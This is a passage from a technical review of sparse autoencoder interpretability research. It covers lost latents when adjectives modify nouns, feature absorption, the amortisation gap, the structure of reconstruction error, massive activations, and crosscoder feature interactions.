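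The evidence for curved structure is mainly visual. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidate groups of latents and judged that roughly half had some non-linear structure, including a circle for the first digits of years. In the later work, five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents. Neither paper tests whether changing the latents changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and both leave that to future work.

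The choice of latents is also unstable. Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents matched by 15 to 50 per cent, while the spaces the latents covered together matched by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. The autoencoders thus reconstruct from mostly the same products overall but divide them into latents differently, so a single latent's combination of directions is weak evidence that the network uses that combination as a unit.

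## Adding an adjective to a noun: do active features add up?

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should be an easy case for an additive dictionary. The latents for "shovel" should stay active, and some latents for "yellow" should become active too. Bolik and colleagues tested this on eight language models and found that in deeper layers, adding a single adjective switched off about half of the latents that had been active on the noun.

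They compared whole sets of active latents rather than individual latents. These sets carry meaning. When they grouped 30,000 snippets of text by how many latents the snippets shared, one group was about political conferences and another consisted of entries listing the meanings of a name. But overlap between sets was a poor guide to human concepts. In most categories, it hardly correlated with how typical people rated each member to be. For example, people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

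### A toy model in which the prediction holds

Bolik and colleagues first checked that an SAE can behave as predicted when the additive model is exactly right. They built artificial activations by summing the directions of the features present in each input, with each feature present in 20 per cent of inputs. They trained ReLU SAEs on these activations, then presented two features separately and together. If one feature activates latents 3 and 8 and the other activates latent 5, the pair should activate 3, 5 and 8. If the pair activates only 3 and 5, recall is two thirds because one of the three expected latents is missing, and precision is 1 because no unexpected latents are active.

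With 50-dimensional activations and up to 100 features, recall and precision were mostly between 0.8 and 1. The prediction also held in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features, as long as the SAE had enough latents. It held for wide SAEs even when the feature directions came from a dictionary trained on a real model.

A high score doesn't show that the latents match the true features. Bolik and colleagues point out that a very small SAE can score high because many inputs activate the same few latents.

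### Half the noun's latents disappear

For the real test, Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences of prompts by hand. Each sequence begins with a bare noun, as in "This is a shovel", then adds as many as five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. The adjectives come before the noun, so they can influence the model's activations at the noun. The researchers recorded latents only at the noun and counted how many of those active in the bare prompt were inactive in the longer one.

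The main example is the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, and an SAE with about 16,000 latents. Between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's latents disappeared, depending on the layer and the number of adjectives. Losses were smaller in early layers and levelled off at about 50 per cent in deep ones, even with one adjective. Going from one adjective to five typically increased the loss by about 20 percentage points, and the first adjective usually removed the most latents. The pattern was broadly the same in the other models.

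In a TopK SAE, a new latent for "yellow" has to displace another one, so some loss is unavoidable. The GPT-2 SAEs in the study are TopK SAEs, but the Gemma SAEs can activate more latents on some tokens than on others.

The count also gives a barely active latent the same weight as the strongest one. If the lost latents were mostly weak, the representation of "shovel" might have changed very little. Weighting each latent by its activity in the bare prompt would show how much of the noun's representation disappeared.

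More seriously, the experiment lacks a control that changes the sentence without describing the shovel. Adding an adjective moves the noun later and changes the word before it, and either change could alter which latents are active. Prompts such as "Well, this is a shovel" would show how many latents disappear when only the noun's position changes.

### A lost latent need not mean an interaction

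Adding an adjective should switch off some latents even if the dictionary is perfect. The noun comes straight after the article in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel". A latent for that grammatical position would rightly switch off, whatever the noun.

Crossing two nouns with the presence or absence of an adjective would separate this from an interaction. Here are two hypothetical latents, both of which count as lost when "yellow" comes before "shovel":

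| Latent | Shovel | Yellow shovel | Bucket | Yellow bucket | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun straight after an article | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shovel, unless an adjective precedes it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Only the latent for "shovel" behaves configurally, because the adjective's effect depends on the noun. The published lost-latent rates combine both kinds, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss is due to interactions. We would expect the first adjective to have the large effect it does if many lost latents track grammatical position, since later adjectives don't change whether the noun directly follows the article.

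### Faded or suppressed?

Bolik and colleagues also checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's computation. They took the SAE from the layer where a latent disappeared and applied it to all earlier layers. In the middle layers of the small Gemma model, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active at some earlier point in the longer prompt, usually on the noun. In Llama 3.1 8B the figure was about 40 per cent at most depths.

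They take this to mean that the model still uses many of the lost latents. That reading is generous, because a property can be present in an early layer without later layers using it. The result would also be easier to interpret with a comparison group, because if randomly chosen latents were active earlier nearly as often, the 60 per cent would not be evidence of anything specific to the noun.

Next they looked at each lost latent's pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before applying its threshold. A strongly negative value suggests that something in the activation is opposing the latent, while a value near zero suggests only that the evidence for it has weakened. In the small Gemma model, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, so most had apparently faded rather than been suppressed.

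Two of the other models gave different results, possibly because of how their SAEs work. In Mistral-7B, nearly all of the lost latents had pre-activations that were negative rather than near zero. Its SAE uses plain ReLU, so a lost latent's pre-activation must be zero or less, and only values from −0.1 to 0 could count as near zero. In GPT-2, few of the lost latents had near-zero or negative pre-activations, so the rest were above 0.1. Many of these latents were probably still responding to the noun but were no longer among the fixed number of largest latents that its TopK SAE keeps.

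### Interference between directions

Lost latents could be a side effect of superposition. Suppose a latent needs a pre-activation above 0.5, "shovel" contributes 0.8, and "yellow" contributes −0.4 because its direction has a slight negative overlap with the latent's. The total of 0.4 is below the threshold, so the latent switches off even though the network has only added "yellow" to "shovel". The pre-activation also ends up near zero, as it did for most of Gemma's lost latents.

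To test this explanation, Bolik and colleagues added randomly chosen atoms to the activation for the bare noun. In early and middle layers of the Gemma models, this switched off about as many latents as real adjectives did. But real adjectives switched off more latents in deeper layers, a trend the random atoms did not reproduce. They concluded that interference may contribute but doesn't explain the whole effect.

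However, the simulation is a poor imitation of adding an adjective. It added up to 2,000 random atoms, scaled so that their combined length matched that of the original activation. An adjective probably adds far fewer directions, and related rather than random ones, so the simulated losses could be too high or too low.

A better simulation would take the change that "yellow" makes to another noun and add it to "shovel":

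activation for "shovel" + (activation for "yellow bucket" − activation for "bucket")

This gives the activation that "yellow shovel" would have if the adjective's effect didn't depend on the noun. Any latents that disappear in this sum disappear without the network making the adjective and noun interact. If the real phrase loses many more latents, the network itself must be combining the two words non-additively. Averaging the change over many nouns would make the test less dependent on the choice of "bucket".

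### Feature splitting and absorption

A more specific latent might also replace the one for "shovel". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this problem using the first letters of words. In one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, a latent was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and its atom contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main latent's atom, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that direction as the main latent usually did. When they removed the component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

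This is called feature absorption. It differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones, such as separate latents for words beginning with "L" and "l". After a split, the narrower latents together still cover the general feature, whereas absorption leaves a gap in a latent that otherwise seems to have a clear meaning.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption because, as with "red square", the penalty is lower when one latent represents "short" and "starts with S" together than when each has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on a toy model with four independent features, and it recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider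 and sparser dictionaries.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one latent for fruit replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Representing k fruits with the general latent takes k − 1 fewer active latents, but it drops the details of each fruit and so adds reconstruction error. If α is the size of each fruit's distinctive component, the general latent gives a lower total loss when the penalty λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). The two outcomes would look different in the shovel test, because absorption in the *HiPACE* sense keeps the general latent and loses the specific ones.

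Every yellow shovel is a shovel, so the phrase has the kind of hierarchy that leads to what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. But a dictionary of 16,000 latents is unlikely to have one for yellow shovels, let alone for a shovel with five adjectives. The absorbing latent would have to be broader, perhaps one for old tools.

Bolik and colleagues argue that absorption is not the main cause of the lost latents, because the Gemma SAEs lose them at rates similar to other SAEs even though their Matryoshka design reduces absorption. This comparison is weak because the other SAEs were trained on different language models. Comparing widths is more useful. Absorption increases with width, so if it were the main cause, Gemma SAEs with 262,000 latents should lose noticeably more than those with 16,000, but Bolik and colleagues report broadly similar trends for both.

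Even without absorption, the usual SAE training loss does not reward keeping a latent active across related inputs. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty being computed separately for each input. An SAE can use one set of latents for "shovel" and another for "yellow shovel" without increasing the loss, as long as each set is sparse and accurate. Adding a term that rewards consistency across inputs reduced both problems without worsening reconstruction.

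Work on images supports the same conclusion. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows that shuffling an image's patch activations leaves an ordinary SAE's training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not penalize a grass latent for being inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn. Encouraging neighbouring patches to share latents improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings, although reconstructions of real activations lost some fine detail.

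### Context-dependent computation

The remaining explanation is that the network really represents a shovel differently when an adjective describes it. Losses that grow with depth fit this, since later layers have had more opportunity to combine a word with its context. Bolik and colleagues also had a language model write a description of each latent and then use it to predict where the latent would be active. Predictions were slightly worse for lost latents than for those that stayed active, perhaps because lost latents depend more on context. The difference was small compared with the variation between latents, and the researchers call it weak evidence.

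If this explanation is right, even an ideal dictionary would lose latents, because the loss would reflect a real change in the network. Interference and absorption instead come from how the SAE encodes the activation. The lost-latent rate alone isn't enough to tell these three causes apart.

### The amortisation gap

The SAE's encoder may be partly responsible, because it computes each latent from one fixed weighted sum and a threshold. Classical sparse coding instead searches for the best latents for every new input, adjusting them all together until the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty stops falling. An encoder avoids this search by learning a single rule for all inputs, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

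In the earlier example of three features 120° apart, the encoder missed feature 2 when features 1 and 2 were present at strengths 2 and 1. A fresh search with the same atoms finds both strengths, slightly reduced by the penalty.

Different encoder weights would not solve the problem for every input. If at most two of the three features occur together, the correct value of latent 1 whenever feature 1 is present is

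x₁ + 0.58 |x₂|

where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in the activation. A weighted sum followed by a threshold can't compute that absolute value. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version: when a network packs sparse features into fewer dimensions, an encoder of this form must have a gap even if the features are recoverable in principle.

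A more powerful encoder can narrow the gap. O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and gave each method the true dictionary. Searching afresh for each input recovered the features best, and an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 per cent higher than a standard SAE encoder. On GPT-2, automatic descriptions of the hidden-layer encoder's latents had a median F1 score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. Descriptions of latents from the search method also scored about 0.6, although O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised that method.

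### Combinations missing from training

The encoder learns its rule from the combinations in its training data, so new combinations are a harder test. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations that left out certain pairs of concepts. In the simplest case, concept 1 appeared with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 appeared together only in the test. This is like training on yellow buckets and red shovels and testing on yellow shovels.

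The larger experiments varied the dictionary and the method of finding latents separately. The score is the average correlation between each true concept and its matching latent, so 1 is perfect.

| Dictionary | How latents are found | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | Fresh search for each input | About the same |
| Learned by classical sparse coding | Fresh search for each input | 0.75–0.95 |
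| True directions | Fresh search for each input | About 0.95 |

Replacing the encoder hardly helped because most of the SAE's atoms pointed in the wrong directions. Changing the strength of the sparsity penalty in the search helped only modestly, raising the score with 5,000 concepts from about 0.25 to at most 0.4. More training data didn't fix the SAEs either. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the number of examples from 100 to 100,000, the scores of ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45.

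TopK SAEs were an exception in small problems. With 100 concepts, their atoms were close to the true ones, and they scored about 0.87 on new combinations. They lost this advantage with thousands of concepts. Classical sparse coding also failed to learn a good dictionary at that scale, and its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. A fresh search with the true dictionary still worked, so the information was recoverable.

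### Encoder, dictionary or additive model?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. This is convincing for repairing an SAE after training, since even an ideal search can't recover the right concepts from the wrong atoms. But the SAE learns its atoms and encoder together, so a poor encoder may have caused it to learn the wrong atoms.

One of their experiments supports this. They started from the atoms of a trained SAE, replaced the encoder with a fresh search, and continued learning the dictionary. With 100 concepts, the TopK dictionary's score on new combinations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates. The ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries also improved, but more slowly.

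Another experiment shows that a bigger encoder isn't enough to recover new combinations. With three concepts in two dimensions, adding a hidden layer made recovery nearly perfect for familiar combinations. But it failed completely on the withheld pair, because the SAE encoded every new activation as one of the combinations from training. The gains that O'Neill and colleagues found from hidden layers might therefore not carry over to new combinations.

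Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated every activation by adding concept directions, so a false additive assumption can't have caused any of these failures. An SAE can therefore fail at composition even when its additive assumption is exactly right. This makes the lost "shovel" latents weaker evidence that the network's features don't add.

Bolik and colleagues' toy model succeeded on an easier test, so its success need not conflict with these results. Any pair of features could occur in training, and every feature always had the same strength. The score also measured only whether the latents for two features combined as expected, not whether each latent matched a true feature. Real phrases may be closer to the harder test, since an SAE's training data will include many shovels and many yellow things but few yellow shovels.

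Evidence from real models is limited to familiar combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on latents from Gemma 2 2B for eight text tasks. Classifiers using classical sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.6 per cent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 per cent for the raw activations. They found no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

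Adjective-noun phrases would be a practical way to test whether active features add up. An experimenter could remove every sentence about yellow shovels from an SAE's training text, keep those about yellow buckets and red shovels, and then count the latents lost on "yellow shovel". Choosing latents by a fresh search over the same atoms and repeating the count would show how much of the loss comes from the encoder. Comparing the activation for the real phrase with the sum built from "yellow bucket" would show whether the network had added the features for "yellow" and "shovel".

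## What the reconstruction error contains

If a dictionary loses an interaction between two parts, the interaction must be in the reconstruction error, because the contrast of the activation equals the contrast of the reconstruction plus the contrast of the error. Earlier work had mostly measured the size of the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied its structure and found that a simple rule predicts much of it.

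### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B. For about 247,000 activations, they calculated the error e = x − x̂ and fitted a linear regression that predicts it from x. This splits the error in two:

e = (Bx + c) + n

The matrix B and the constant c are chosen to make the prediction as accurate as possible. The part in brackets is the linear error, and the remainder n is the nonlinear error. The regression was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on the others, so overfitting doesn't explain its success.

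Such a regression can work because a dictionary may lack some of the network's features. If a missing feature has its own direction, a weighted sum of the activation's components gives exactly what the dictionary left out.

In the Gemma models, the regression predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, which Engels and colleagues summarise as about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict. In both Gemma and Llama, a weighted sum of the activation's components usually accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in squared length, though less in the first and last few layers.

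The regression appears to do more than correct the length of the reconstructions, which in Gemma were about 10 per cent shorter than the originals. If it corrected only length, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

Larger dictionaries mostly reduced the linear error. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, dictionaries with about the same number of active latents left a nonlinear error that was a roughly constant share of the activation's variance, even as dictionary size grew by orders of magnitude. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with size, although there were fewer dictionaries to compare. There were too few Llama dictionaries to run this test.

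If the trend in the middle layers continues, larger dictionaries will never remove the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also fitted a curve to the total error, and it levels off higher than the nonlinear error does, which implies that some linear error would remain too. Both conclusions extrapolate well beyond the dictionaries they tested.

### What the two parts may be

Engels and colleagues suggest that the error consists of features the dictionary hasn't learned, mistakes the SAE makes in representing features it has learned, and a dense remainder, meaning anything in the activation that a few directions can't capture, such as noise. They think that unlearned features and the dense remainder make up most of the linear error, and that the SAE's mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error.

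They tested the method on data with a known answer, using an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations. They added noise either to these activations, to imitate a dense remainder, or to the SAE's output, to imitate its mistakes. The regression's estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. The method worked less well on activations built from random directions, so its success depends on real activations resembling sums of SAE atoms.

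They also trained two new SAEs on the error from one Gemma dictionary, one on the linear part and one on the nonlinear part. They chose this dictionary because the two parts were about equally large. The SAE for the linear error left about 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left about 59 per cent. Automatic descriptions of the latents were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear error.

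Another test used the length of each part. If an activation is a sum of features at right angles, each with a typical strength when present, a weighted sum of the feature strengths can predict the activation's squared length. For example, if two features have strengths 2 and 3 when present, the squared length is 4 with only the first, 9 with only the second, and 13 with both. Weighting the first strength by 2 and the second by 3 gives the same totals. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict with a weighted sum than that of the linear error, so the nonlinear error probably contains fewer unlearned features.

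All these differences go in the expected direction, but the ones between the new SAEs are small. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) provide better evidence about the linear error. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical text, so that the latents didn't have to cover everything else. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general-purpose ones, and in the larger Gemma model the remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable. This is what one would expect if much of the linear error in a general-purpose dictionary comes from specialised features it had no room for.

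The source of the nonlinear error is less clear. Engels and colleagues kept the atoms of trained SAEs but replaced the encoder with a search for the best latents for each activation, which should largely remove the amortisation gap. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, while the nonlinear error barely changed. The encoder therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. The atoms could be wrong, or the limit on active latents could be too strict.

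### Linear error can be configural, and nonlinear error need not be

"Nonlinear" here describes how the error depends on the activation, not on the parts of the stimulus, so nonlinear error is not the same as configural information. A network may already have computed an interaction between those parts and stored the result along a direction of its own, in which case a linear regression can recover it from the activation.

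The next table compares two invented networks. The first has one number for each of two parts and a third for their combination, but its dictionary has no atom for the combination. The second just adds two features, at strengths 2 and 1, but its dictionary can use only one latent at a time.

| Parts present | Network 1: activation | Network 1: error | Network 2: activation | Network 2: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
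| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| First | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Both | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Interaction contrast | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the first network, the error is a copy of the third number in the activation, so the regression predicts it perfectly. All the configural information is in the linear error. In the second network, the error contains an interaction that is absent from the activation, because the dictionary has to drop the weaker feature when both are present. No linear function of the activation can predict this interaction. A fresh search for latents wouldn't help, since the limit of one active latent would still apply.

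The same reasoning holds in general. The constant c cancels, which leaves

contrast of error = B × (contrast of x) + contrast of n

The linear error can therefore contain an interaction only if the activation does, whereas the nonlinear error can also contain one that the SAE created. Engels and colleagues used ordinary text and didn't vary parts of the input independently, so their results don't show whether either error contains configural information. The composite test could show this if an experimenter fit B on ordinary images, then calculated both errors for the four composite faces.

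Reconstruction error has many causes that have nothing to do with relations between parts. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unusual inputs often increase it and typos activate spurious latents in GPT-2. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that simple correlations between features are enough to make an SAE go wrong, even when every feature is linear.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that an ideal dictionary would leave a conjunction entirely in the error. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the error if the feature varies widely while each latent is inactive. If the feature occurs only when some latent is active, the dictionary has to build part of the feature's direction into that latent's atom. For example, a dictionary with a latent for dogs but none for labradors should add a little of the "labrador" direction to the "dog" atom. A conjunction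 of A with B occurs only when A does, so part of its direction should end up in the atom for A.

This can make the error smaller without recovering the interaction. Suppose the atom for the first part, in the first network, also adds 0.5 to the third number. The error in that number is 0.5 when both parts are present and −0.5 when only the first is. The total squared error over the four cases falls from 1 to 0.5, but the contrast of the error is still 1.

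### What the error does to the model

The usual way to measure the effect of the error is to replace x with x̂ while the model runs and see how much worse it predicts text. Researchers often report the loss recovered,

1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "loss with zeros" means that the experimenter replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. If the normal loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3, the SAE recovers 90 per cent of the loss.

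That can sound better than it is, because replacing an activation with zeros does enormous damage. O'Neill and colleagues' paper on medical text cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. With the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute.

Both parts of the error contribute to this damage. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the model regained roughly as much performance as the size of that part would suggest, perhaps slightly more for the linear error. But this doesn't show that the nonlinear error contains meaningful information, since removing a distortion would also improve performance.

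*What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports a preliminary test of subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. The results suggest that some of the error contributes to later computation, but the test didn't examine the error's linear and nonlinear parts separately.

#### Are the errors unusually harmful?

If SAEs tended to lose information that is especially important for the model's predictions, such as relations between parts, their errors should harm those predictions more than other changes of the same size. Wes Gurnee reported this effect in GPT-2 small in 2024. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

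Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a completely random direction is mostly one the model hardly uses. They instead moved the activation along the difference between two other activations, which is a mixture of real features if activations are sums of features.

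Changes of this kind affected the model's predictions about as much as SAE errors did. The two effects were nearly equal in layer 6, but the match varied considerably from layer to layer. Engels and colleagues write that the gap disappears with the better baseline, which slightly overstates the result given this variation.

The reply is convincing but limited. SAE errors don't seem to be uniquely damaging, so the damage is not evidence that they contain something special. But they are still about as harmful as adding a random mixture of real features, which is a concern. An average over ordinary text could also hide a severe loss on the few tokens where a particular relation matters.

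Other evidence suggests that GPT-2's activations have some structure that a list of latents doesn't capture. Real activations tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes to the activation barely affect the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE latents lack these plateaus, even when they share some statistical properties with real ones. One possible reason is that real activations contain latents that belong together, but the result doesn't establish this.

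### How large is the error now?

Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that some of the almost perfect reconstruction scores reported for recent dictionaries are badly misleading. Many transformers produce massive activations, a few enormous values on certain tokens, which can be mostly the same whatever the input. In the middle layers of the ten language models Delisle and Tan studied, these values caused a single direction to account for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. An SAE can therefore score very well by reconstructing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

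In DINOv2, for example, the dominant direction accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance in patch activations. Delisle and Tan's SAEs failed to reconstruct 34.3 per cent of the variance in the remaining directions. Those directions accounted for 3.8 per cent of the total variance, so the overall error was 0.038 × 0.343, or 1.3 per cent.

The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Missing another tenth of the variance outside that direction would raise the reported error by only about 0.01 percentage points. Across the language models, SAEs with 64 active latents missed 12 to 33 per cent of this variance. Their dictionaries were fairly small, with four latents for each dimension of the activation, so larger ones might do better.

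Delisle and Tan also checked dictionaries that other groups had released. The table gives the error outside the dominant direction divided by the overall error, so a value near 1 means the overall error is a fair summary.

| Released dictionaries | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's for GPT-2 | 1.02–1.05 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all activations | 98.8 |
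| Qwen Scope, without extreme activations | About 1.03 |

The figure of 98.8 is somewhat unfair to Qwen Scope, because its developers removed extreme activations before training. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so massive activations probably didn't distort their results much.

One remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 per cent in the other language models. In DINOv2 the error fell only from 34.3 to 33.3 per cent. Most of the missing variance is therefore not a side effect of massive activations. Delisle and Tan measured only the size of the error, so we can't determine from the newer figures how much of it is linear or configural.

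*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error doesn't directly measure whether a given property can still be predicted from the reconstruction. An experimenter could test this more directly for eye spacing or the colour of a square by training one probe on the activations and another on the reconstructions, then comparing their accuracy.

### Accurate reconstructions that explain little

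A small error doesn't show that the latents match the network's features. In the earlier example of three features 120° apart, the directions cancelled and left no error. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of partial cancellation, where two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions. The SAE reconstructs the activation exactly but returns strengths of 0.2 and 0.

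*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on artificial activations with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the features, and even in the best of ten settings only 3.6 per cent of the features had a closely matching atom. However, these SAEs were far from sparse. In several settings almost half of the 256 latents were active at once, and accurate reconstruction is easy when there are more active latents than dimensions.

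Delisle and Tan found something similar in real models. Their SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, but each training run used a different group of latents to do so. Each latent points only partly along that direction, and the group's other components cancel. Removing one latent upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents that seemed most important had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

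Even a perfect and stable reconstruction can leave the computation unexplained. Dorrell describes an extreme case in which a very wide dictionary has one atom for each data point. For the four composite faces, this dictionary would have one latent per face. It would reproduce the responses of 9, 3, 4 and 2 exactly, including their contrast of 4, but no latent would show that the faces have a top half and a bottom half.

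## Features that meet at the same neuron

Even a perfect reconstruction leaves out how features combine inside an MLP. Features add up at the input of each neuron, and the neuron's nonlinearity can then make one feature's effect depend on another. *Interactions between crosscoder features* derives a measure of this dependence and uses it to train crosscoders in which one feature dominates each neuron's input. The measure concerns the network's own neurons, unlike the product terms that Koromilas and colleagues added to a decoder.

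### When two inputs interact

Suppose two features drive a ReLU neuron. The first adds 3 to the neuron's input, and the second adds or subtracts 2. The table shows the output of three such neurons.

| Inputs from the two features | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 and −2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 and 2, with a bias of −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

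In the first row, the total never falls below zero, so ReLU changes nothing and the effects add. Two features can therefore share a neuron without interacting there. In the second row, the second feature has no effect alone but cancels most of the first feature's effect. In the third, neither feature can overcome the bias alone.

For a ReLU neuron, the contrast can't exceed the smaller of the two inputs, which is 2 in all three rows. Adding 2 to the input raises the output by 0 to 2, so the second feature's effect can differ by at most 2 depending on whether the first is present.

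### An error term in a compact proof

The measure comes from research on compact proofs, which establish a limit on how badly a model can perform on a dataset. Running the model on every example gives the exact answer but takes the most computation. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove a similar limit with less computation, so researchers can judge an explanation by how tight the limit is and how much computation the proof takes. Researchers wrote earlier proofs by hand for small models that performed tasks such as modular addition. A crosscoder could in principle replace much of that manual work.

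Crosscoders, which Anthropic (2024) introduced, suit this purpose because the same latents describe every layer. Let u be the latents' values for one input, D_l the matrix of atoms for layer l, and f_l the function that the layer computes. If the reconstruction was off by at most ε in the previous layer, it is off in layer l by at most

Kε + ‖f_l(D_{l−1} u) − D_l u‖

Here K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The second term is the distance between the layer's output on the reconstructed input and the crosscoder's reconstruction of that output.

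Applying the formula layer by layer gives a limit on the error in the model's final activations, but this limit can grow quickly. If K is 2 and the second term is 0.1 in every layer, an initial error of 0.1 gives limits of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 after the first three layers, and about 205 after the tenth.

The proof bounds the second term with little computation by treating the layer as if it processed each feature separately and added up the results. The layer's real output differs from this sum when features interact. As a very simple approximation for an MLP, the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. The dominant feature can differ between neurons and between tokens.

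The resulting interaction metric, for a dominant feature i and another feature j at neuron k, is

I(i, j) = ‖wₖ‖ × |uⱼ (vₖ · dⱼ)| / N

The vector vₖ contains the neuron's input weights and dⱼ is the latent's atom, so uⱼ(vₖ · dⱼ) is the amount that feature j adds to the neuron's input. Multiplying the size of this amount by the length of the neuron's output weights, ‖wₖ‖, shows how much it could affect the layer's output. Dividing by N, a measure of the typical size of the activations after the MLP, makes the result comparable across layers.

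If ‖wₖ‖ is 0.5 and N is 1, all three neurons in the table score 0.5 × 2 = 1, although the features interact in only two of them. The metric is an upper limit on the interaction, which is what a proof needs, but a high score isn't evidence that two features interact.

The researchers also derived a version that keeps the two largest inputs, a and b, and calculates ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). It correctly gives 0 for the first neuron and −2 for the second. However, it leaves out the bias, on the grounds that the bias is the same whichever features are present, so it also gives 0 for the third neuron, which detects a conjunction. The experiments used the simpler metric.

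### Concentrating each neuron's input on one feature

The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 latents, with about 20 active on each token, and reconstructed activations at 17 points in the model. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest contributor to a neuron's input supplied about 30 per cent of it on average. If 20 latents contributed equally, each would supply 5 per cent.

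The researchers then added a training penalty on the average size of all the contributions except the dominant one. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60 per cent with essentially no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising the share to 80 per cent increased reconstruction loss by about 20 per cent, and raising it to 92 per cent increased the loss by about 25 per cent.

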